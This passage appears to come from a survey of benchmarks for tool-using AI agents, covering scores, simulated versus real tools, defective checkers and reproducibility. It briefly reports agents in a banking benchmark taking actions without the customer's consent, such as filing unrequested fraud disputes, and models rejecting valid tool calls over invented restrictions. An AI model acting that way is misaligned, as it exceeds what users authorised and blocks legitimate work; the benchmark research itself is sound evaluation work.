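Repeating each task measures the agent more precisely on those tasks, but removes only some of the error in predicting how it would do on others. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, eight attempts at each of 50 tasks reduce the margin of error from 14 points to about 5. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, eight attempts give the same score as one. The margin then stays at 14 points, because another 50 customer requests might contain more of the kind it can't handle.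 Reducing the margin in that case requires more tasks.

### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

The original results are now history. In 2024, GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, with 61.2% on retail and 35.2% on airline. Claude 3 Opus reached 44.2% and 34.7%, and GPT-3.5 only 20.0% and 10.8%. Scores have risen a lot since then:

| Domain | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Leading models, 2026 |
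| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 61% | 74% | 92% |
| Airline | 35% | 56% | over 80% |
| Telecom | not yet released | 34% | 99% |
| Banking | not yet released | not yet released | 51% |

The columns don't measure progress exactly, since Sierra corrected many tasks along the way and the simulated customer changed as well.

Telecom is saturated. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a compilation of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, a difference of less than half a task out of 114. These scores suggest that the simulated customer now makes critical errors less often than the 6% rate that Barres and colleagues found in 2025. Telecom was the hardest domain in 2025 but the first to reach its ceiling. One reason may be that the automatic checks on each task's solution leave few faulty tasks to hold scores down. The tasks also combine faults from only 15 groups, which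 may make the domain easy to train for.

The strongest models are close to saturating the retail tasks. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* listed Claude Opus 4.6 first at 91.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second at 91.7%. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports only that leading models routinely exceed 80% on airline, retail and telecom. The airline set has 50 tasks and a history of wrong answer keys, so it can no longer separate strong models well.

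Weaker models can still improve on these domains. According to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, Aleph Alpha reported that its Kolibri-1 model scored 94.7% on telecom, but 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on banking. A developer who published only the telecom score would mislead readers about how well such a model serves customers.

#### Banking and voice

Sierra added the banking domain in March 2026, and scores on it remain low. The agent has to search 698 internal documents for the rules, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. At launch, GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 25.5% on a single attempt and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%.

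Searching is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave agents the right documents at the start, the best score was still only about 40%. Sierra also found that many models carried out the expected actions and then took others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a new card. Agents therefore still have trouble getting consent, even though the older domains no longer reveal much of this problem.

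The newest scores come from an independent tester, Artificial Analysis, whose *τ³-Banking Benchmark* puts Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. If the banking domain has about 96 tasks, as Zhang and colleagues' combined count for airline and banking suggests, less than one task separates the three.

Sierra also released a voice version, in which the simulated customer has an accent, calls from a noisy place and interrupts. Its τ³-bench announcement reports success rates of 31% to 51% for voice agents with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. The most common problem was that the agent misheard a name or an email address early in the call, couldn't verify the customer, and had no way to continue.

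## Simulated tools and what they leave out

Many benchmarks simulate the tools as well as the customer, in one of two ways. Developers can write a tool as code, like the functions of the τ-bench shop, which read and change a small database. Alternatively, a language model can take the tool's schema and the agent's call and write a response that such a tool might return.

A model can simulate thousands of tools, but its responses may contradict one another. If an agent books a table and then requests a list of bookings, a coded tool finds the new booking in its database, whereas a model will probably leave it out unless its prompt mentions it. Coded tools avoid this problem but take far more work to build, as API-Bank's 73 tools did. They also fail only in ways their programmers thought of, while real services time out, limit how often a client can call them and sometimes return unexpected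 output.

### ToolAlpaca

In 2023, Tang and colleagues wanted to know whether small language models could learn to use tools they had never seen. They needed training examples with many different tools, but finding or building that many working services would have taken too long. Instead, they picked 500 web services at random from a public list of more than 1,400 and took only each one's name and short introduction. ChatGPT then wrote a description of each tool, documentation for about five functions, and a machine-readable specification. The real services didn't have to work, and nothing ensured that the invented functions matched the actual ones.

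Language models then played all three parts in each example:

- The user (ChatGPT) wrote ten requests per tool and answered the assistant's questions.
- The assistant (GPT-3.5) chose the calls and wrote the final answer.
- The tool (ChatGPT again) made up a response to each call.

Tang and colleagues dropped tools that handled anything other than text. They also discarded runs that had more than five steps, made no relevant call or contained output that a program couldn't parse. This left 426 tools and 3,938 instances averaging 1.66 steps. The assistant made only one call in 64% of the instances. Discarding long runs is an easy way to remove those in which the assistant lost track of the task, but it also removes the runs in which a model simulating a tool is most likely to give contradictory outputs.

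The prompt for the tool makes such contradictions likely. It contains the tool's name, its specification and the current request, but no earlier calls. The model must return realistic data, with at least three results if the request sets no limit. If an agent created an account in a login service and then asked for a list of accounts, the model would invent three or more, and the new account would appear only by luck. If it didn't appear, an agent checking its work would wrongly conclude that its first call had failed. The missing history doesn't matter for a single look-up, such as the public holidays in Japan.

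One annotator reviewed 100 instances and judged 88% of the requests solvable, 92% of the tool responses effective, and 80% of the action sequences and final answers accurate. Errors in a fifth of the examples would be far too many for a benchmark, but the training still worked, apparently because the tools were varied. With the same number of instances, a model trained on 10 tools passed 51% of the validation cases and one trained on 400 tools passed 70%. Coding 400 tools at API-Bank's pace would take more than 500 person-days.

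#### Scores on simulated and real tools

The test set has 100 cases on ten new simulated tools and 114 cases on eleven real services. A GPT-4 judge compared each run with an answer written by a person, and passed it only if both the calls and the final response were right. People also graded the runs on simulated tools. The ToolAlpaca models are versions of Vicuna, an open model, after training on the corpus. These are the pass rates in percent:

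| Model | Simulated tools, GPT-4 judge | Simulated tools, people | Real services, GPT-4 judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| ToolAlpaca-13B | 70.0 | 75.0 | 61.4 |
| ToolAlpaca-7B | 60.0 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.0 | 25.0 | 12.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.0 | 16.0 | 7.9 |

Training on simulated tools clearly helped with real ones, since the 13B model's score on the real services rose from 12.3% to 61.4%. It is much less clear whether scores on simulated tools predict scores on real ones. GPT-3.5 scored about the same on both, while ToolAlpaca-13B scored 8.6 points lower on the real services, perhaps because it had got used to ChatGPT's way of imitating a tool. But the margin of error on this difference would be about 13 points even if all the cases were independent, and they aren't, because one awkward tool can cause ten failures.

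The two halves also use different tools. The simulated ones include a login service and a program for managing business dashboards, while most of the real ones are simple lookups of things like holidays, jokes, fruit and cat pictures. A real service may be harder to use than a simulation of it, but the real tools' easier subjects could hide this. A fair test would send the same requests to a service and its simulation.

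The judge is another source of uncertainty. It passed 60% of ToolAlpaca-7B's runs on simulated tools, whereas people accepted 73%, so it must have failed at least 13 runs that people found acceptable. The gap between the two ToolAlpaca models was ten points in the judge's scores but only two in the human ones. Tang and colleagues nevertheless considered the judge suitable because its scores broadly followed the human ones. Its instructions required every step in the standard answer, so some of the disagreement may come from runs that solved the task with different steps.

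#### The wrong Denver

One of the published runs on real services contains a mistake that a simulated tool would probably not have caused. A user planning a road trip from New York to Los Angeles next week asks about the weather in cities along the way, such as Chicago, Denver and Las Vegas. The ToolAlpaca model sends four city names to a weather service in a single request. The service returns only one place, Denver, with a temperature of 17°C and mist. The response gives its region as New York, with matching coordinates, so this is a small town in New York State, not the city in Colorado.

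The agent misses this and reports mist in Denver. It also gives the current weather, although the user asked about next week. Tang and colleagues present the run as an example of successful tool use. A model simulating the weather service would probably have returned all four cities, or at least the Denver that the user meant. Simulated tools tend to return what the agent was trying to get, so they rarely test whether the agent reads the response carefully.

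### How closely models imitate real tools

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, compared imitations directly with the services they imitate. They called thousands of services on RapidAPI, recorded the responses and had GPT-4o write additional examples. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters, MirrorAPI, on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses from 7,437 services. To measure similarity to the real responses, they used BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100:

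| Test calls | GPT-4o | MirrorAPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful calls to services from the training data | 10 to 15 | 74 to 86 |
| Successful calls to new services | 13.4 | 35.6 |
| Failed calls to new services | 10.7 | 89.9 |

MirrorAPI imitates familiar services well but does much worse on successful calls to new ones. Its score on failed calls is high, possibly because many services word their error messages alike.

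A low BLEU score doesn't always mean a bad imitation, since two correct responses from a joke service can have no words in common. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) deals with this by using a judge whose rubric covers format, facts, consistency and completeness, and allows live figures to differ. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well each response fitted the documentation and the request. On successful calls to new services, o1-preview, which wasn't trained for this task, got 7.7 out of 10 and MirrorAPI got 6.9, so the responses rated most plausible weren't the ones most like the real service's.

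Guo and colleagues then ran agents on 158 requests with the real services, with MirrorAPI, and with GPT-4o simulating the tools. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services, while scores with GPT-4o were much lower. ToolAlpaca's test set lacks this kind of comparison. However, the comparison covers only working tools, because Guo and colleagues first removed every request that involved an unavailable one. They had also dropped connection failures from the training data, and they acknowledge that their simulator doesn't test how agents handle such failures.

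Removing tool failures can change which agent looks better. When a version of MirrorAPI simulated the tools, GPT-4o passed 30.9% of tasks using ToolBench's search method, which can back up and try another path, and 32.0% using a single line of reasoning. Guo and colleagues suggest that retrying helps less when fewer tools fail.

#### Keeping track of changes

Most of these services only return information. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested whether models can also play tools that change something. They took 400 calls from 167 coded environments and gave each model the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code. The model had to predict the response and every change to the state, and a program compared its prediction with what the code had actually done. The table shows how often seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview,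 got the whole state right:

| Changes the call should make | Lowest and highest score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The scores recover slightly for the largest changes because some of these are repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Having the models reason first made little difference to most of them. GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7% on calls that change the state, and Gemini rose from 22.7% to 24.0%.

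The test is strict, as one wrong field makes the whole state wrong. Some fields contain the exact time the code ran, which no model could predict, but such fields appear in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of those failures.

Agents often couldn't have noticed these errors. GLM-5 gave exactly the right response to 82% of the calls that change the state, but got the state right for only 21%. In one case, a tool checks a one-time password and should update five fields. Six of the seven models returned the correct message, but none produced the correct state. An agent would carry on and might run into a contradiction several steps later.

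Models also rejected valid calls for made-up reasons. Three models rejected a call to add three wildlife observations because of "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, which is about the latitude of Washington, D.C. A fourth rejected it on the grounds that the observations were duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. In a benchmark, an error like this could make an agent fail a task even though its call was valid.

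Tang and colleagues gave ChatGPT neither the state nor any code, so it had much less help than Liu and colleagues' models. But an invented tool has no true state to get wrong, so what matters is whether its responses agree with one another. Some newer simulators supply the missing context. *SynthTools* (2025) gives the model a description of the current state, and *Gecko* (2026) uses earlier tool responses to keep later ones consistent.

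*Gecko* also uses conversations from BFCL to measure how much of the problem remains. A judge correctly identified 96.7% of successful runs when BFCL's own coded tools produced the responses, and 91.3% when a model played the tools. It correctly identified 87.5% of failed runs in both cases. The simulated responses were still useful, but they led the judge to mistake more successful runs for failures.

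Lu and colleagues rely on the model as little as possible. When a call means the same as a recorded call, their simulator returns the recorded response. It writes a new response only for small differences, such as a request for another file format. Of the responses that agents received, 78.9% were byte-for-byte identical to real ones.

### Defects in coded tools

A tool simulated in code keeps track of changes, but it can still behave differently from the real service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checks coded imitations of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions with the real app. A baseline that relied only on the documentation scored 53.3% on F1, a measure combining precision and recall. Like the models in *EnvSimBench*, it rejected many valid calls because of invented restrictions.

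A coded tool can also contradict its own description. In September 2026, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, published an audit of 34 state-changing tools from four benchmarks. For each tool, they turned the description into a list of testable conditions, such as what must be true before a call and what should change afterwards. They call this list an executable contract. Where they could run the tools, a program then made calls on fresh copies of the environment and compared the state before and after. They confirmed seven defects, most of which they had found by reading the code:

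| Benchmark | Tool | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | add data to a phone line | accepts lines that aren't active |
| τ²-bench | cancel a flight reservation | never makes the seats available again |
| MedAgentBench | write to a medical record | reports success but writes nothing |
| AgentDojo | update a scheduled payment | can't turn off a recurring payment |
| AgentDojo | reserve a rental car | doesn't store the end time |
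| AgentDojo | invite a user to Slack | never uses the email address for the invitation |
| MM-ToolSandbox | list Venmo activity | ignores the requested sort order |

(AgentDojo tests agents' security, and MM-ToolSandbox tests tool use with images.)

The rate of seven defects in 34 tools can't be generalized to all such tools, because Bellibatlu and colleagues included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench for their known defects and hand-picked tools from the other two benchmarks. They later covered all 25 state-changing tools in AgentDojo and found that at least five don't match their descriptions. One of these cancels a calendar event, which should then disappear from the calendar, but the tools that list events still return it. One would expect this sort of contradiction from a tool simulated by a model.

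The true number could be higher than five. When they planted defects in real tools to test their program, it missed most of them, usually because none of its test calls triggered the defect.

#### Data for a suspended phone line

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the `refuel_data` tool adds data to a customer's phone line for a fee. Its description, which the agent reads, requires the line to be active, but the code that checks this is commented out and never runs.

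Bellibatlu and colleagues used the tool to request 40 GB for line L1009, which was suspended. The tool should have returned an error and changed nothing. Instead, it added the data, created a draft bill for $80 and reported success. A customer would be paying for data they couldn't use, and the agent would have no sign of the problem.

To find out whether this could affect a score, they took the 1,120 telecom tasks whose reference solution adds data, out of the full set of 2,285 generated tasks. (The benchmark's published results use about 114.) They changed each solution to suspend the line, add the data while the line was suspended, which the tool's description forbids, and then reactivate the line. The official checker passed all 1,120 altered runs. After they restored the missing check in the tool, the checker failed all of them.

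However, Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed all of these runs themselves. In the original reference solutions, the line is always active when the agent adds data, so the defect makes no difference. The airline defect makes no difference either, because none of the reference solutions reach it. The airline checker would also be unlikely to detect the missing seats, because the same faulty tool produced both databases it compares.

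An agent can still take a route that the reference solution doesn't, but the audit had no agent runs to examine. It therefore doesn't show how often agents add data to suspended lines, so any effect on published τ²-bench scores is unproven.

### MedAgentBench's missing writes

The MedAgentBench defect affects every task in which the agent has to write something. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 tasks based on the work of hospital doctors and uses the records of 100 anonymised patients. In half of the tasks, the agent only has to find information. In the other half, it may have to record a measurement or order a test, a referral or a drug. In one of these, it looks up a patient's potassium level and orders a replacement dose if the level is too low.

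The records are on a working server that uses FHIR, a common standard for exchanging medical data. The harness sends the agent's read requests to this server and returns the real responses. It never sends write requests to the server. It only checks that their data is valid JSON, then returns a message to the agent that the server has accepted and executed the request.

Jiang and colleagues explain this choice by the server's startup time, which is about 90 seconds. Because no task changes the records, they don't have to restart the server between tasks. Restarting it for all 300 tasks would take seven and a half hours per model if the tasks ran one at a time. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept the simplification but object that the agent gets a false report of success.

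The checker can't compare final states, because the state never changes. Instead, it looks for the success message in the transcript and applies hand-written rules to the data the agent tried to send, which is closer to comparing a call with an annotated answer. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.3% for 12 models, therefore measure whether agents wrote the right request. They are still informative, since an agent that orders the wrong dose will fail. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, treats the requests as proposed orders, not completed actions.

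The missing writes also make the environment inconsistent. If an agent records a blood pressure reading and then opens the record to check it, the reading won't be there. The agent might reasonably conclude that the write had failed and send it again.

Agents also don't see the errors a real server would return. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran two small models on 50 of the tasks, for 1,000 runs in total. The agents issued 189 orders for services such as tests and referrals, but none of them were on the server afterwards. The agents sent some orders to the server's general address instead of the one for that type of order. When the researchers sent the same order to both addresses, the server accepted it at the specific address and returned an error at the general one. The agents had received a success message whichever address they used.

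The harness's failure to return address errors didn't produce false passes in the experiment, because none of the 251 passing runs had used an address that the server would refuse. The scores may be too low, though, since an agent that saw the error could have corrected the address and tried again. The harness could return these errors without extra restarts, because a rejected order changes nothing on the server.

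A second version of MedAgentBench gave the agent better instructions and tools, and GPT-4.1 reached 91% on it, but the environment stayed the same. *PhysicianBench* (2026) avoids the problem by giving every task its own copy of a FHIR server, where agents can create orders. This requires more computing, but it lets an agent check its own work and a checker read the record the agent leaves.

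## Real servers and the problem of changing answers

A benchmark can also connect the agent to real services instead of imitating them. The agent then has to deal with the timeouts and call limits that simulated tools usually leave out. A real service may return only the first 30 of 200 results, so an agent that never asks for the next page will miscount them. Some tools also have quirks that a model has to discover. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models looking up a share price often gave the Yahoo Finance server the same start and end date, which causes an error.

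Real responses can also be very long. A map search may return details of dozens of places, and a browser tool may return the full code of a web page. In *The Tool Decathlon*, between 15% and 35% of runs included an overlong response, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. Many of the tasks were logically simple, such as comparing prices. Luo and colleagues tried having a second model summarise each response. This helped two agents with map tasks but made no difference or made results worse in browser and finance tasks, perhaps because the summaries left out details the agents needed.

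Real services also make the test less stable, because answers change and services shut down. If a developer tests one model in March and another in June, the second test may be harder, and the developer won't be able to tell from the scores.

### How ToolBench lost its services

ToolBench had this problem on a large scale. In 2023, Qin and colleagues collected 10,853 tools from the RapidAPI marketplace, with 53,190 endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request). After dropping those that returned errors or were otherwise unreliable, they kept 3,451 tools and 16,464 endpoints. Because the services would change, they warned that researchers should compare models on the same versions. But outside developers ran the services, so researchers could not keep the versions fixed.

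Some months after the release, Guo and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with the same models and settings. They tested GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, a Llama model trained on ToolBench's data, each with a single line of reasoning and with ToolBench's search method. These are the pass rates on one group of 200 tasks, in percent:

| Agent | Originally reported | Repeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, single line | 41.5 | 35.2 |
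| GPT-3.5, search | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| ToolLLaMA, single line | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 57.0 | 34.0 |

ToolLLaMA with search was slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 with search in the original results but 19 points behind in the repeat. Lost services may not be the only cause, because ToolBench's judge was also unreliable. Three same-day runs of GPT-3.5 with a single line of reasoning scored between 31.5% and 37.5%, so the drop from 41.5% to 35.2% could be partly noise. Noise is much harder to accept as an explanation for ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop.

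To find out how many endpoints still worked, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 write a test call for each one:

| Result of the test call | Endpoints | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Parsing error in the benchmark's local files | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| Could not connect | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Error about the parameters | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
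| Other error | 248 | 1.5% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that 55.6% of the endpoints were unstable, but this overstates how many services had disappeared. The largest group of failures came from the researchers' own errors in processing the documentation, which they later fixed. Of the other 12,217 endpoints, about 40% failed. Bad calls by GPT-4 may also have caused some of the parameter errors, since a program sorted the errors by keywords. Still, losing even 40% would make many tasks impossible.

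### StableToolBench's cache and simulator

Guo and colleagues repaired the benchmark by putting a server of their own between the agent and RapidAPI. They called the result StableToolBench. When the agent makes a call, the server works through up to three steps:

1. It searches a cache for an earlier call to the same endpoint with the same arguments. If it finds one, it returns the stored response.
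2. If the cache has no match, it calls the real service.
3. If the real service fails, GPT-4 writes a response based on the endpoint's documentation and up to five recorded calls.

The server then adds the new response to the cache, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same response, even if GPT-4 generated it. By February 2024, the cache held 164,980 responses.

To test stability, Guo and colleagues disabled some of the tools that still worked. Scores fell clearly as they disabled more tools in ToolBench's original set-up, but with the new server, disabling half the tools, the most they tried, moved the pass rates of eight agents by no more than 2 points. GPT-4 with search, for example, went from 69.7% to 69.9%. Changing the version or temperature of the GPT-4 model that simulated the tools moved scores by up to about 4 points. The server therefore allows fair comparisons between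 two agents if the gap between their scores is reasonably large.

The cache would probably answer a smaller share of calls from new agents than it did in the published tests. There, it answered about 97% of calls from the four agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, and 76% to 91% of calls from four others. But an earlier version that contained 92% of the entries answered only about 35% of calls from all eight. The last 8% must therefore account for most of the hits, probably because they came from recent runs of these agents on the same tasks. A new agent that words its arguments differently would get more responses from real services or from GPT-4.

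Guo and colleagues also tested whether the simulated responses were realistic. Three annotators compared real and simulated responses from 70 endpoints. The annotators often couldn't choose between the two, but when they did, they more often picked the simulated one as more realistic. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, a reviewer judged that 90% reasonably followed the documentation. The researchers also made five different calls to each of 60 simulated endpoints, and only two endpoints gave the same response twice.

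These tests measure whether a response looks plausible, which is a lower standard than being correct. Guo and colleagues accept this, arguing that a simulated weather service only needs to give a reasonable temperature. But they also prompt GPT-4 to leave the error field empty and give a useful response, so an agent that sends a nonsensical request may get a helpful answer where a real service would return an error.

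### Fetching the right answer at test time

MCP-Universe, which Salesforce AI Research released in August 2025, keeps the services live and updates the answer key instead. It has 231 tasks on 11 MCP servers with 133 tools, for maps, code repositories, finance, 3D design, web browsing and web search. The checkers are programs of three kinds:

- Format evaluators (4) check whether the agent followed instructions about the form of its answer.
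- Static evaluators (32) compare the answer with a fixed fact, such as how many goals a footballer scored.
- Dynamic evaluators (48) fetch the current answer themselves, such as the price of a future flight or the number of issues in a GitHub repository.

Suppose a task asks how many open issues a GitHub repository has. The agent answers 212, and the evaluator requests the current count from GitHub and compares the two numbers. If the repository has 230 open issues a month later, the agent needs to answer 230. The same program can grade the task as long as GitHub's interface stays the same.

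Timing can still cause problems. If someone opens a new issue between the agent's request and the evaluator's, a correct run may fail. If the service goes down, the evaluator can't find the answer either. A task's difficulty can also change, because counting 230 issues may take more pages of results than counting 20. And some facts that look fixed can change, since financial data providers often adjust old share prices after a stock split.

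Luo and colleagues also replaced any task that a model could easily do without the tools, which makes MCP-Universe less vulnerable than MCP-Atlas to answers from memory. They did the same with tasks that a model could solve consistently within five tries, so the low scores partly result from how they chose the tasks.

GPT-5 scored highest in the original results, at 43.7%, followed by Grok 4 at 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 29.4%. These models are now more than a year old. The difficulty of the tasks didn't seem to come from changing answers. GPT-5 passed 66% of the dynamic evaluators and 62% of the static ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the static ones, with 62% against 55%. Scores also depended on the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI's o3 scored 26.4% with the standard harness and 31.6% with OpenAI's own.

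### Running real software that can be reset

Fetching the answer works for questions, but a task that changes something also needs a known starting state, as in τ-bench. Two other benchmarks from 2025 set up that state in real software before each run and check the result with a script afterwards.

#### MCPMark

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 127 tasks on five services: Notion, GitHub, a file system, the database PostgreSQL and the browser tool Playwright. Each task starts from one of 38 prepared states, such as a Notion workspace built from a popular template or a repository with a realistic history. After the agent stops, a script checks the result, and the harness then restores the starting state. The scripts average about 210 lines.

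A human expert and a language model wrote most of the tasks together. The model proposed a task and drafted the script, and the expert completed the task with help from a second model. The expert then changed the final state by hand to see whether the script could tell success from failure. This tests whether the script accepts near-misses, as the official τ²-bench checker later turned out to do. The team also rechecked every task that no model had solved.

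In September 2025, GPT-5 completed 52.6% of the tasks on average, but only 33.9% in all four attempts. Agents generally did better on software that ran locally than on GitHub and Notion, which the harness reached through their official online services. These are the success rates of three models, in percent:

| Model | PostgreSQL (local) | Files (local) | Playwright (local) | GitHub (remote) | Notion (remote) |
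| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 57.5 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 42.0 |
| Grok 4 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 35.0 | 14.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 16.3 | 21.4 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that models were trained on less data from remote services, where rate limits and access restrictions make examples hard to collect. This is plausible, but each service has its own tasks, and the tasks on remote services may be harder. GPT-5 also did slightly better on GitHub, which is remote, than on the local browser tasks. A more convincing test would give agents the same tasks on GitHub and on a local program with similar functions.

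#### Toolathlon

*The Tool Decathlon* presents a broader benchmark, Toolathlon, with 108 tasks, 32 applications and 604 tools. In one task, the agent has to grade a programming assignment for a teacher. It must find the students' emails, download the attached Python files, run each one, and enter a grade in Canvas, the course software. A file that runs correctly gets 10 points and any other gets 0. Some students submitted more than once, and only their latest submission counts.

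Building this task on Gmail would be impractical. A realistic inbox needs messages from many senders, so every research team would have to register many Google accounts and restore the inbox before each run. Toolathlon instead runs Poste.io, an open-source email program, in a container (an isolated environment that a script can create and delete). Canvas and the shop software WooCommerce run in containers too. An agent can therefore change grades or orders without affecting anyone, in the same software that real schools and shops use.

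Other applications, such as Google Sheets, Notion and the data service Snowflake, stay online. A few tasks depend on facts that change, such as NVIDIA's current shareholders or train times. For these tasks, the checking script follows a reference procedure to get the current answer, much like MCP-Universe's dynamic evaluators.

Running so many applications is a lot of work for anyone testing a model, so the developers offer a hosted service. According to EvalScope's *Toolathlon Official Service Wrapper*, researchers connect their model to it and need no application accounts of their own. The service runs and scores the tasks, which should also reduce differences between teams' results.

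The team released a final version, Toolathlon-Verified, in June 2026, after people had reviewed the tasks, answers and checkers. Anthropic used this version in the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. The first row below comes from the original benchmark and the others from Anthropic's tests, all in percent:

| Model | Average success | At least one of three attempts | All three attempts |
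| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (October 2025) | 38.6 | 51.9 | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 73.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9 | 88.0 | 71.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3 | 86.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7 | 84.3 | 65.7 |

The highest score more than doubled in nine months. Most of the gain probably comes from newer models, though some may come from corrections to the tasks. The top three models are only four successful runs apart, out of 324 each, which is too small a difference to rank them.

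Anthropic fixed the financial data to a snapshot taken at the time of the tests, because live prices would have drifted. It also reports that at least one answer key still referred to a code repository that had since been renamed. Anthropic left such faults in place because they affect all models equally.

Harness failures had a larger effect on scores than the differences between the top models. On the public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2%, almost 4 points less than in Anthropic's tests. In 11 of its 324 attempts, the harness produced no record of a run, and the leaderboard counted these as failures. Without them, the score would be about 79%, close to Anthropic's figure. A benchmark that uses real software should report such attempts separately so that readers can tell infrastructure failures from agent failures.

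### Four meanings of "real"

Papers also disagree about whether benchmarks other than τ-bench count as real. *The Tool Decathlon* lists MCP-RADAR and MCPEval, two other MCP benchmarks, as having real environments in its comparison table, while Luo and colleagues mark both as lacking real-world integration. *The Tool Decathlon* also lists AppWorld's environment as real in the table but calls it a "high-fidelity simulation" in the text.

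It helps to ask four separate questions:

- Schemas: does the agent read the descriptions of tools that people actually use?
- Code: does a call run the actual software?
- Data: do the responses contain information from the world, or records that someone made up for the test?
- Tasks: did a user actually want this done?

Here is how the main benchmarks compare:

| Benchmark | Schemas | Code | Data | Tasks |
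| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench | written for the test | written for the test | invented | written by researchers |
| ToolBench | real | real, while the services last | real | written by ChatGPT |
| StableToolBench | real | recorded, real or simulated | partly invented by GPT-4 | a subset of ToolBench's |
| MCP-Universe | real | real | mostly live | written by researchers |
| MCPMark | real | real | prepared from templates and existing projects | written by experts and a model |
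| Toolathlon | mostly real | real | prepared accounts and some live data | taken from websites or written by researchers |
| MCP-Atlas | real | real | live data and prepared accounts | written by experts |
| DynamicMCPBench | real | mostly replayed | recorded | written by a model |
| AutomationBench | imitations of business apps | simulated | invented | based on customers' workflows |

Toolathlon's schemas are "mostly real" rather than fully real because many open-source MCP servers had bugs or lacked a tool that the tasks needed. The developers repaired them or wrote their own. This was sensible, because a broken tool would have made tasks impossible, but agents in the benchmark may therefore have better tools than agents that use the public versions.

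AutomationBench, which the software company Zapier released in 2026, is almost the reverse of ToolBench. Its 47 apps are simulated, but its tasks follow patterns in the work Zapier's customers automate, such as sales, finance and support. The agent must search for the right endpoints, obey several layers of company policy and make dozens of dependent calls. A program then checks the final state of the apps. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.0% on a private set of tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 17.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 17.0%.

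The same model scored 80.6% on Toolathlon, which uses real software. The two scores show that a benchmark can be difficult for a strong agent without real services, since long workflows, company rules and strict checks can be enough. They don't show that simulated apps are harder, because the two benchmarks use different tasks.

Real tasks are the rarest of the four. None of the benchmarks in the table is a collection of requests recorded from users. This can matter because test authors tend to write more carefully than users do. MCPMark's instructions average 289 words and often specify the result in detail, which makes the result easier to check. Toolathlon deliberately keeps its requests short. In one, the agent must update a table of job candidates from their CVs and work out the right format from the existing entries. This is closer to how people write to a colleague, although researchers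 still chose the wording.

The kind of realism a developer needs depends on what the test is for. Real schemas are useful for testing whether a model understands unclear documentation. Real code matters most for testing error handling, and real data for testing how a model handles long or messy responses. A company that wants to predict how many of its customers' requests an agent will complete needs realistic tasks above all, and may be better off with good imitations of its own tools than with live access to someone else's.

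### Why the benchmarks stay small

MCP-Universe, MCPMark and Toolathlon have only 108 to 231 tasks each, largely because every task needs a working environment and a tested checker. Each MCPMark task took an expert three to five hours to build, or roughly 400 to 600 hours for the whole set. Each Toolathlon task took four to six hours to build, and each round of checking added about five more, so the whole set would take close to 1,000 hours with just one round.

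The checking scripts are only part of the reason for the small size. MCP-Atlas uses a judge instead of scripts, but its tasks still took 4.6 hours each to create, about the same as MCPMark's. Scale AI could produce 1,000 of them mainly because it spent far more hours in total. Having models generate the tasks takes much less human work, and DynamicMCPBench has 1,845 tasks made this way, but its checker rejected many runs that people considered correct.

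Toolathlon has 108 tasks, so at a success rate of 80%, a single run has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The benchmark can still separate weak agents from strong ones, but it is already of little use for ranking the best agents, because their scores are so similar.

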